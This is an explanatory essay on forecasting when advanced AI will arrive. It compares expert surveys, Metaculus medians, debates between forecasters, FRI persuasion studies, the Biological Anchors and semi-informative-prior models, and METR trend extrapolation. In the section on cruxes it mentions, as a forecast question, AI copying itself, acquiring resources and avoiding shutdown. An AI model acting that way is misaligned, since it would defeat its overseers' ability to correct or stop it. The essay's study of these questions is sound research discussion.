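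Their result may not hold for AI progress over longer periods. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so they cover only about five years of progress, and experts could disagree more about its pace over decades. The sample is also small. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 completed the survey, and the final sample included only two economists from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent names.

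The survey also provides a rough check on the dispute about LEAP, because its respondents gave probabilities for very similar scenarios. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and superforecasters gave it 13%, both well below the 23% share of votes that LEAP's experts predicted. We would expect such a gap if titotal is right, although the two surveys had different respondents and took place months apart.

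### How far a whole group can move

A group's median date can change by more than the current gap between groups. In August 2020, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and they have updated their answers ever since.

| Time of forecast | Median date | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
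| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years |

The median moved about 40 years closer, from about 2070, in less than five years. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters put half of their combined probability between October 2026 and April 2038, so 2070 was far outside the range they considered likely. Within months, the median shifted to a date more than three years later, but by late 2026 it had returned to within two weeks of its early 2025 date. The wait it implied was then nearly two years shorter, because that much time had passed.

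Some of this movement may come from new participants, since the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 in early 2025 to 1,900 in late 2026. LEAP avoids this problem by comparing the same people's answers over time. In Waves 1 and 8, panelists forecast AI's importance in 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

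### What remains under a single definition

Published dates differ partly because forecasters define the AI they are predicting differently. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2027, about six years before they expected the more demanding system in Barnett's question.

But groups that use the same definition can be decades apart. 80,000 Hours compares several forecasts that use Metaculus's definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a stronger interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022, so new information explains some of the difference. It can't explain the disagreement between the two camps that Adamczewski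 found in the FAOL answers, because they answered the same question at the same time.

LEAP gives the best estimate of how much experts actually disagree, because its experts answer identically worded questions within a few weeks of each other. Disagreement between them still accounts for about half of the variance in their forecasts. That figure is an average over questions about topics such as work hours and test scores, and the share for AGI dates could be larger or smaller. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from misread questions. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it, and panelists may have misread others without anyone noticing.

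## Why experts who see the same evidence disagree

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between two people who follow AI closely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, that same year. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

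Patel attributes most of the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's timelines to how likely each thinks it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their estimates depend on their views on whether today's methods are good enough, how much AI can speed up AI research, and whether success on tests carries over to whole jobs.

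### Whether present methods are enough

Patel had recently changed his mind. He once gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

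AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. He recalls that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the fall of 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, persistence and a wide knowledge of ideas that nobody has yet combined. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. If past breakthroughs mostly combined known ideas, an AI that is good at combining ideas may make the next breakthroughs.

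Toby Ord and Patel disagree about how far the mathematical results generalize. Ord sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies want better models, not new theory. His reply is good if progress continues to come from many small improvements, but weaker if the remaining obstacles require an idea unlike anything researchers have tried.

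According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's doubts are about common sense, routine physical work and agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without help), which he considers harder for AI than mathematics or coding. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Erdil suspects that evolution made some everyday abilities very complex. He already counted mathematics among the easier skills, so a famous proof gives him less reason than it gives Patel to expect everything else soon. Patel thinks AI research is like mathematics and that better AI research will bring the other abilities.

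### Whether AI can sharply speed up AI research

Erdil says the main difference between him and Kokotajlo is how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and most of the data stay fixed. AIs that do AI research find ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better AI researchers, which find further improvements. If the loop continues long enough, ten years of progress might take six months.

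The loop could also slow down, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months. Five rounds would take about 33 months if each later round takes 70% as long as the one before, but about nine years if each takes 130% as long. The first round is identical in both cases, so proof that AI is speeding up research today doesn't show whether later rounds will get shorter or longer.

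There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The last two figures measure how much researchers use AI, which can grow much faster than their results.

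Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that the loop will continue through many rounds. Computing power is one possible limit, since a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. A reader replying to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an article about such limits, considered the difficulty an open question. The reader still thought that even people without AI help, and with a fixed stock of chips, would need more like 3 to 10 years than 30 to automate machine-learning research.

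Data is another possible limit. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Patel and Jerry Han that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. An AI that could do a machine-learning researcher's job could do that too, so the finding doesn't necessarily favor the skeptics.

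Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that AI improves only at what developers can measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel answered with several measures that seem hard to game, including prediction error on unseen text, how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. These would let an AI check much of its own research. But lower prediction error wouldn't show that an AI was becoming a good manager or nurse.

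### From tests to whole jobs

A reader named Jim told Patel that he used AI at work every day and wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel largely agrees about present systems. He says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He bases his forecast on future progress. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and he thinks this would again improve AI at everything.

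The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disputes that last step. AI companies now train models in simulated work environments. According to the company Mechanize, each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure. The essay quotes Zhengdong Wang's remark that "we used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale", whereas developers now have to work to unlock each one. If that continues, automating AI research won't quickly produce the abilities needed for other jobs. AI could build the environments itself, but it would need a way to recognize good work in each job, which is easier for coding than for management.

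Experts also disagree about physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. AI would have to do all the necessary work in mines, factories and power plants, including work that depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

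Erdil's median is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how much will remain to be done after that.

### How one answer moves a date

Erdil once had a similar debate with Matthew Barnett, when both worked at Epoch AI. They forecast when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year, presumably because of AI. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060, largely because Erdil thought common sense and agency were harder for AI to acquire.

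A simple calculation shows how sensitive a median can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p to an intelligence explosion that brings full automation before 2029. Without one, she expects slower progress, in which the chance that full automation has still not arrived halves every 15 years from the start of 2029. Then, t years into that period:

chance of no full automation yet = (1 − p) × 2^(−t/15)

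Her median date is when this reaches 50%.

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2044 |
| 10% | 2041 |
| 20% | 2039 |
| 40% | 2032 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

Raising the probability from 20% to 55% moves the median by at least ten years, although her view of slower progress has not changed. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, although their dates suggest a larger gap. Both thought the danger serious enough to need a plan. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano falls between them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development.

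The forecaster's median also depends on how hard she thinks the slower route is. If she keeps the 20% but decides that common sense and physical skill are hard enough that each halving takes 40 years, her median moves from 2039 to 2056.

Erdil's own forecast has moved about this much. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the automation of all remote work about 30 years away. Less than two years later, his median for full automation was 14 years away. He and Patel still disagree, but both moved toward earlier dates as AI improved, so the evidence affected both.

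### Base rates and mechanisms

Experts disagree partly because they have different starting points. Some start with base rates, meaning how quickly comparable technologies changed the world in the past. *What will be left for us to work on?*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website AI as Normal Technology, takes this approach. It says that the last stage of adopting a technology, in which organizations restructure around it, takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required new farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities, as well as more horsepower.

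The other approach is to reason from how AI works. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to speed up progress and remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data. On this view, electricity and steam are poor guides because neither could do research to improve itself. People who prefer base rates have heard many arguments that some new technology was different, and they trust history more than long chains of reasoning.

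The rule for updating a probability shows why new evidence doesn't bring the two sides together:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress will be fast ÷ chance of the evidence if it will be slow)

Suppose Dana gives fast progress a 50% chance and Elias gives it 10%. Both then see a result that they consider three times as likely if progress will be fast as if it won't. Dana's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and Elias's from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50.

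Elias may also read the result differently. If he remembers that self-driving cars impressed people in demonstrations years before they carried many passengers, he may consider an impressive test score only 1.2 times as likely if progress will be fast as if it won't. His estimate then rises from 10% to 12%. He would learn more from seeing AI replace workers across an industry, but that would take longer to happen.

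### Experiments in which opponents argued it out

FRI has run two studies to test whether discussion narrows such gaps. Both were mainly about the risk of catastrophe, not dates. The subjects overlap, since AI can't cause a catastrophe this century unless it becomes powerful enough in time, but people who agree on a date can disagree completely about the danger.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Since nobody could score forecasts for 2100, it also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

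*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarizes the tournament's few questions about dates. For one of them, participants estimated when a single AI system would pass a two-hour test of imitating a person, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread among specialists in AI grew by 35%. Only nine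 of those specialists answered, so a few people could have caused the increase. Still, discussion appears to have brought superforecasters closer to one another without bringing them closer to the experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. Participants who worried most about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Participants also mentioned more ordinary problems. One wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Another doubted that comment threads could change minds on such complex questions.

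FRI's next study gave opponents more chance to understand each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, held written discussions and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

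Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. It isn't clear that the discussion caused even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem either.

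The study also collected some forecasts that bear on timelines:

| Forecast | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economic growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist this century, but their dates for AI becoming the dominant force were 405 years apart. Skeptics expected that many important tasks would still require people for a long time, that robotics would progress slowly, and that there was a real chance people would decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Timing also accounted for part of the disagreement about risk. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand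 years, and the skeptics gave 30%, but the concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole period.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The crux expected to most narrow the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

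Yet learning the answer would do little to resolve the disagreement. If no such finding came by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%. If one did come, the median skeptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5%.

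Participants also considered whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. By their own estimates, learning the answer would leave the typical pair slightly further apart on risk. So the kind of progress that changed Patel's timeline would not have brought these groups closer together, at least on risk.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the typical skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people respond to their peers mostly because they trust them to notice important evidence, and less because they want to fit in.

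Opponents in other fields don't usually convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% called the result complicated. But many thought they had learned where each theory applied. The 22-person study similarly helped by showing that the groups differed more about what powerful AI would do than about whether it would exist by 2100.

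*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, finds that the two sides differ mostly in their forecasts and their views about cause and effect, which suggests that values aren't the main source of disagreement. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, though some of it may not be available until the predicted events happen.

### Incentives and self-selection

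Company leaders have an interest in predicting AGI soon, so a reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* recommended treating their statements as weak evidence. People who predict later dates have interests too. Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize to help automate work (*You Better Mechanize*). A long timeline makes it easier to justify speeding up automation, and Mechanize, which builds training environments, benefits if models need a new one for every skill. Kokotajlo's group became known for a scenario of very rapid progress, so it could lose influence if progress is slow.

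None of this shows that any of these forecasters is insincere, and a forecaster's job doesn't reliably predict their timeline. For example, Erdil now works for an AI company and has a later median than Kokotajlo, who works for a nonprofit. People may also choose their work because of their timelines, in which case their timelines explain their incentives.

Self-selection affected who took part in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter on FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, but offered no personality data. In the 22-person study, FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy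 and the effective altruism community. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree.

There is less evidence that selection or incentives shift the forecasts themselves. Reweighting FRI's LEAP panel had only a small effect, which suggests that ties to effective altruism mattered little there, but most of that panel's questions looked only a few years ahead. The tournament's pattern of extreme long-range forecasts could arise because people reason less carefully when nobody can soon prove them wrong, or because worried experts believed the danger lay further in the future. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that randomly varied the rewards, but everyone in the tournament competed under the same rules.

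## Models that calculate a date from computing power or past effort

Two reports written for Open Philanthropy calculate a date in different ways. Ajeya Cotra's model, Biological Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a company could afford that much. Tom Davidson's model is based almost entirely on how long and how hard people have tried to build AI.

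### How much computation the training would take

In Cotra's model, transformative AI (TAI) means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained one, so there was no record of what it would cost. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide instead, because it shows that general intelligence is possible. The main version of the estimate multiplies three quantities:

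training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of arithmetic operations the AI performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and assumed an AI would need ten times as many. N is the number of examples the AI has to learn from, which rises with the size of the model at a rate Cotra estimated from theory and existing AI models.

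H, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. An AI that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years to find out whether its plan worked. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. H is small if AI can learn short tasks and apply the same skills to long ones, but it could be millions of times larger if AI has to practice long tasks directly.

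With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median estimate is 10^31 operations. Since 10^16 × 32 is about 3 × 10^17, this implies about 30 trillion examples. Cotra also considered two longer ranges of horizons and three other biological reference points, and gave each a weight, her probability that it is the right guide:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning about as efficient as a child's, with an allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
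| Short horizon | Brain-sized AI, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized AI, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized AI, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have performed | 10^41 | 10% |

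The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 operations per second for 32 years, or 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then raised the estimate again because companies could already have afforded the lowest amounts of computation, and would probably have built transformative AI if those amounts were enough.

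To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm, or 10^4 operations per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 operations. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that even this much computation wouldn't be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

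### When a company could afford it

These estimates all assume the training methods of 2020. Better methods reduce the computation needed, so forecasters often combine improvements in methods with hardware and spending in a single measure called "effective computing power". If methods become twice as efficient and a company also buys twice as much computation, its effective computing power quadruples.

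Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the model, lists Cotra's assumptions about growth. The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If we take 2.5 years for the training methods as well, effective computing power grows each year by a factor of:

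2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5

If growth is constant, the wait is then easy to calculate:

years = log(R/C) ÷ log(g)

R is the computation required, C is the computation available at the start, and g is the yearly growth factor. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Scott Alexander published on his blog in February 2026. Starting there, we can compare growth of 2.5 times a year with growth of 10.7 times, the rate that the retrospective reports for recent years:

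| Anchor | Date if g = 2.5 | Date if g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

If the computing requirement is ten times larger, the date moves back by 2.5 years under slow growth and by about one year under fast growth. The estimates for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but their dates are only 32 years apart under slow growth and 12 under fast growth. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the requirement and still get a usable range of dates, provided the growth rate is right.

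In Cotra's full model, spending rises rapidly before 2025 and growth slows later, once spending reaches its cap and chip prices fall more slowly. The model also uses a range of requirements for each anchor instead of a single number. It gives about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

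### Counting the failures so far

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a method that needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's model treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, for example one per year, that have all failed so far. Each failure makes success in the next trial somewhat less likely. In its simplest form, the rule is:

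chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (A + n)

Here n is the number of failures so far, and 1/A is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. If A is 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula from the eighteenth century. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m / (A + n + m − 1)

Suppose the first trial was in 1956, when AI research became a field, and had a 1-in-300 chance of success. All 65 trials through the end of 2020 failed. The chance of AGI in the 16 years up to 2036 is then 16/380, or about 4%, and by 2100 it is 80/444, or 18%.

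The forecaster can also count trials by effort instead of years, measuring effort as researchers' work or as computation spent on AI. If researchers put in as much effort between 2021 and 2036 as in all the years before, that period contains 65 trials instead of 16. The chance of success by 2036 then rises from 4% to 15%, although the rule and the first-trial chance are the same. Rapid growth in investment can therefore justify an earlier date even for someone who knows nothing about how AI works.

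Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, but other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036. The result depends heavily on the chance of success assigned to the first trial. In the yearly example, changing that chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the 2036 estimate from 4% to 1.5%, and changing it to 1 in 2 raises the estimate to 20%. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the model, objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability.

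The rule also doesn't account for how close each trial came to succeeding. A year in which AI learned to write software counts as a failure, just like a year without progress. The model is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a poor final forecast for anyone who has looked at the evidence. Karnofsky used it as a starting point, concluding that we shouldn't be too surprised if transformative AI arrives soon, since the history of AI is short and investment is growing quickly.

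### Adding AI's help with research

Cotra based her growth rates on trends in work done almost entirely by people. Later models include the possibility that AI speeds up the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE of 2025. Both use Cotra's method to estimate the computation needed for AGI. They then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective computing power an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them.

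In these models, the total amount of research rises as AI takes over more tasks, which makes software improve faster. The models also assume that improvements get harder to find, so doubling research less than doubles progress. The final date depends heavily on the gap between 20% and 100% automation. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI starts helping earlier and has longer to bring that date forward.

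In the simplified calculation with slow growth, effective computing power must increase tenfold about 11 or 12 times to reach the medium-horizon anchor, and each tenfold increase takes 2.5 years. If help from AI halved the time for the last four increases, the date would move from 2049 to 2044. In Davidson's full version, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

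### How far apart the models are

The models that Grace and colleagues list have median dates more than 900 years apart:

| Model | Median date |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2052 |
| Whole-brain emulation | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | After 2100 |
| Rate of new insights | After 3000 |

Some of these medians are less informative than they look. A model that gives a 20% chance by 2100 has no median this century, and the exact year matters little. In the yearly example above, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until 2384, which is too far away to be useful for planning. Grace and colleagues also note that some of the forecasts they compare are for AGI and others are for transformative AI.

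A single model can give dates decades apart, depending on its inputs. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters answered questions about the price of computation, spending and training methods. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model and left her estimates of the computing power required unchanged. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was that the superforecasters expected spending on the most expensive training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2 to 2.5 years.

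With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model implied about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They either doubted Cotra's estimates of how much computing power TAI would require or thought that computing power alone would not be enough.

### Objections to the method, and replies

The link from the brain's computation to an AI's abilities is the weakest part of Biological Anchors. Nobody has shown that an AI with as much computing power as a brain, trained on enough data, could do what people do. It might need much less computing power, because engineers can avoid evolution's inefficiencies, or much more, because brains have advantages that nobody understands. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgment, and she wrote that people with other intuitions could reasonably choose different weights.

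Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how transformative AI will be developed.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had named but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, so if it would work by 2050, researchers will probably find a cheaper method before then. This is a good reason to treat the forecast's dates as late, but only for someone who already believes that enough computation would produce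 TAI. If today's methods lack something essential, the true date could be later than any the forecast gives.

Critics also objected to how the model handles uncertainty. Cotra gave wide ranges for the requirement, but according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, her forecasts of prices, training methods and spending were single guesses. The final probabilities therefore left out the chance that those guesses were wrong. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, raising the growth rate from 2.5 to 10.7 brings the date forward by 18 years. At the slower rate, the requirement would have to be more than ten million times smaller to move the date that far.

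The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly argued that a complicated-looking model can depend on just one or two numbers. He thought Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computation, mattered most, and mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast for training methods had little support.

Independent groups also have not tested the model as thoroughly as Sarma and colleagues recommend. Later models don't independently confirm Cotra's estimate of the computing power required, because Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both use her method for calculating it. Any error in the anchors would therefore affect all three models in the same way.

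Defenders reply that explicit assumptions can be corrected. Before Open Philanthropy commissioned its reports, Karnofsky and his colleagues had tried discussing their arguments with AI researchers and economists but couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. Publishing a detailed answer, even a wrong one, gave critics specific claims to dispute. Cotra also released a spreadsheet in which readers could replace her numbers with their own.

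### How the inputs compared with events

The history of Biological Anchors supports this reply. Using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly accurate. She did not account for companies letting training runs last longer. By far her biggest error was assuming that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year.

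Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward TAI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test they are directly trying to beat. Later research showed that the speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It also showed that progress is faster on difficult tasks, where more room for improvement remains, than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

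Correcting only this number in the simplified calculation raises g from 2.5 to about 5.6, which moves the medium-horizon anchor's date from 2049 to 2035.

The superforecasters did worse on spending. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates already included a more expensive one. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 was more than ten times the highest cost known in 2023, but she correctly expected a large increase in spending.

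Revised versions of the models give much earlier dates:

| Version | Event | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with newer inputs | Full economic automation | About 2030 |

The last row comes from *Takeoff speeds update*, which raised the model's yearly growth in effective computing power from about 2.5 times to about 12 times, Epoch AI's figure. Its scenarios range from 2026 to 2035. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

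Correcting one or two inputs turns a forecast from 2020 into one that many experts now find plausible, which is impressive. But agreement with current opinion is weak evidence, because people who revise a model already know which dates others consider reasonable. Events have also tested only half the model. Researchers can measure spending, prices and, less exactly, the efficiency of training methods, but they can't measure how much computation a transformative AI requires until somebody builds one.

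Forecasters can still learn that an anchor is too low. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective computing power passed the median for the lifetime anchor around 2025 without producing TAI, which fits the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. At the same rate, it would pass the medium-horizon anchor around 2031 and the evolution anchor around 2037. If the world economy looked much the same after that, it would be hard to argue that a lack of computing power had been the main obstacle. A defender of the anchors could still argue that training methods had improved less for transformative abilities than for the tasks researchers had measured, so effective computing power was lower than estimated.

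## Extending measured trends, and where extrapolation breaks

A forecaster can extrapolate from AI test results instead of guessing how much computation a transformative AI needs. The forecaster takes a measure that has grown steadily, chooses a level that would amount to human-level work, and calculates when the trend will reach it. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, suits this well because it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

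### From a horizon to a date

If every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, the calculation is short:

time to the threshold = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

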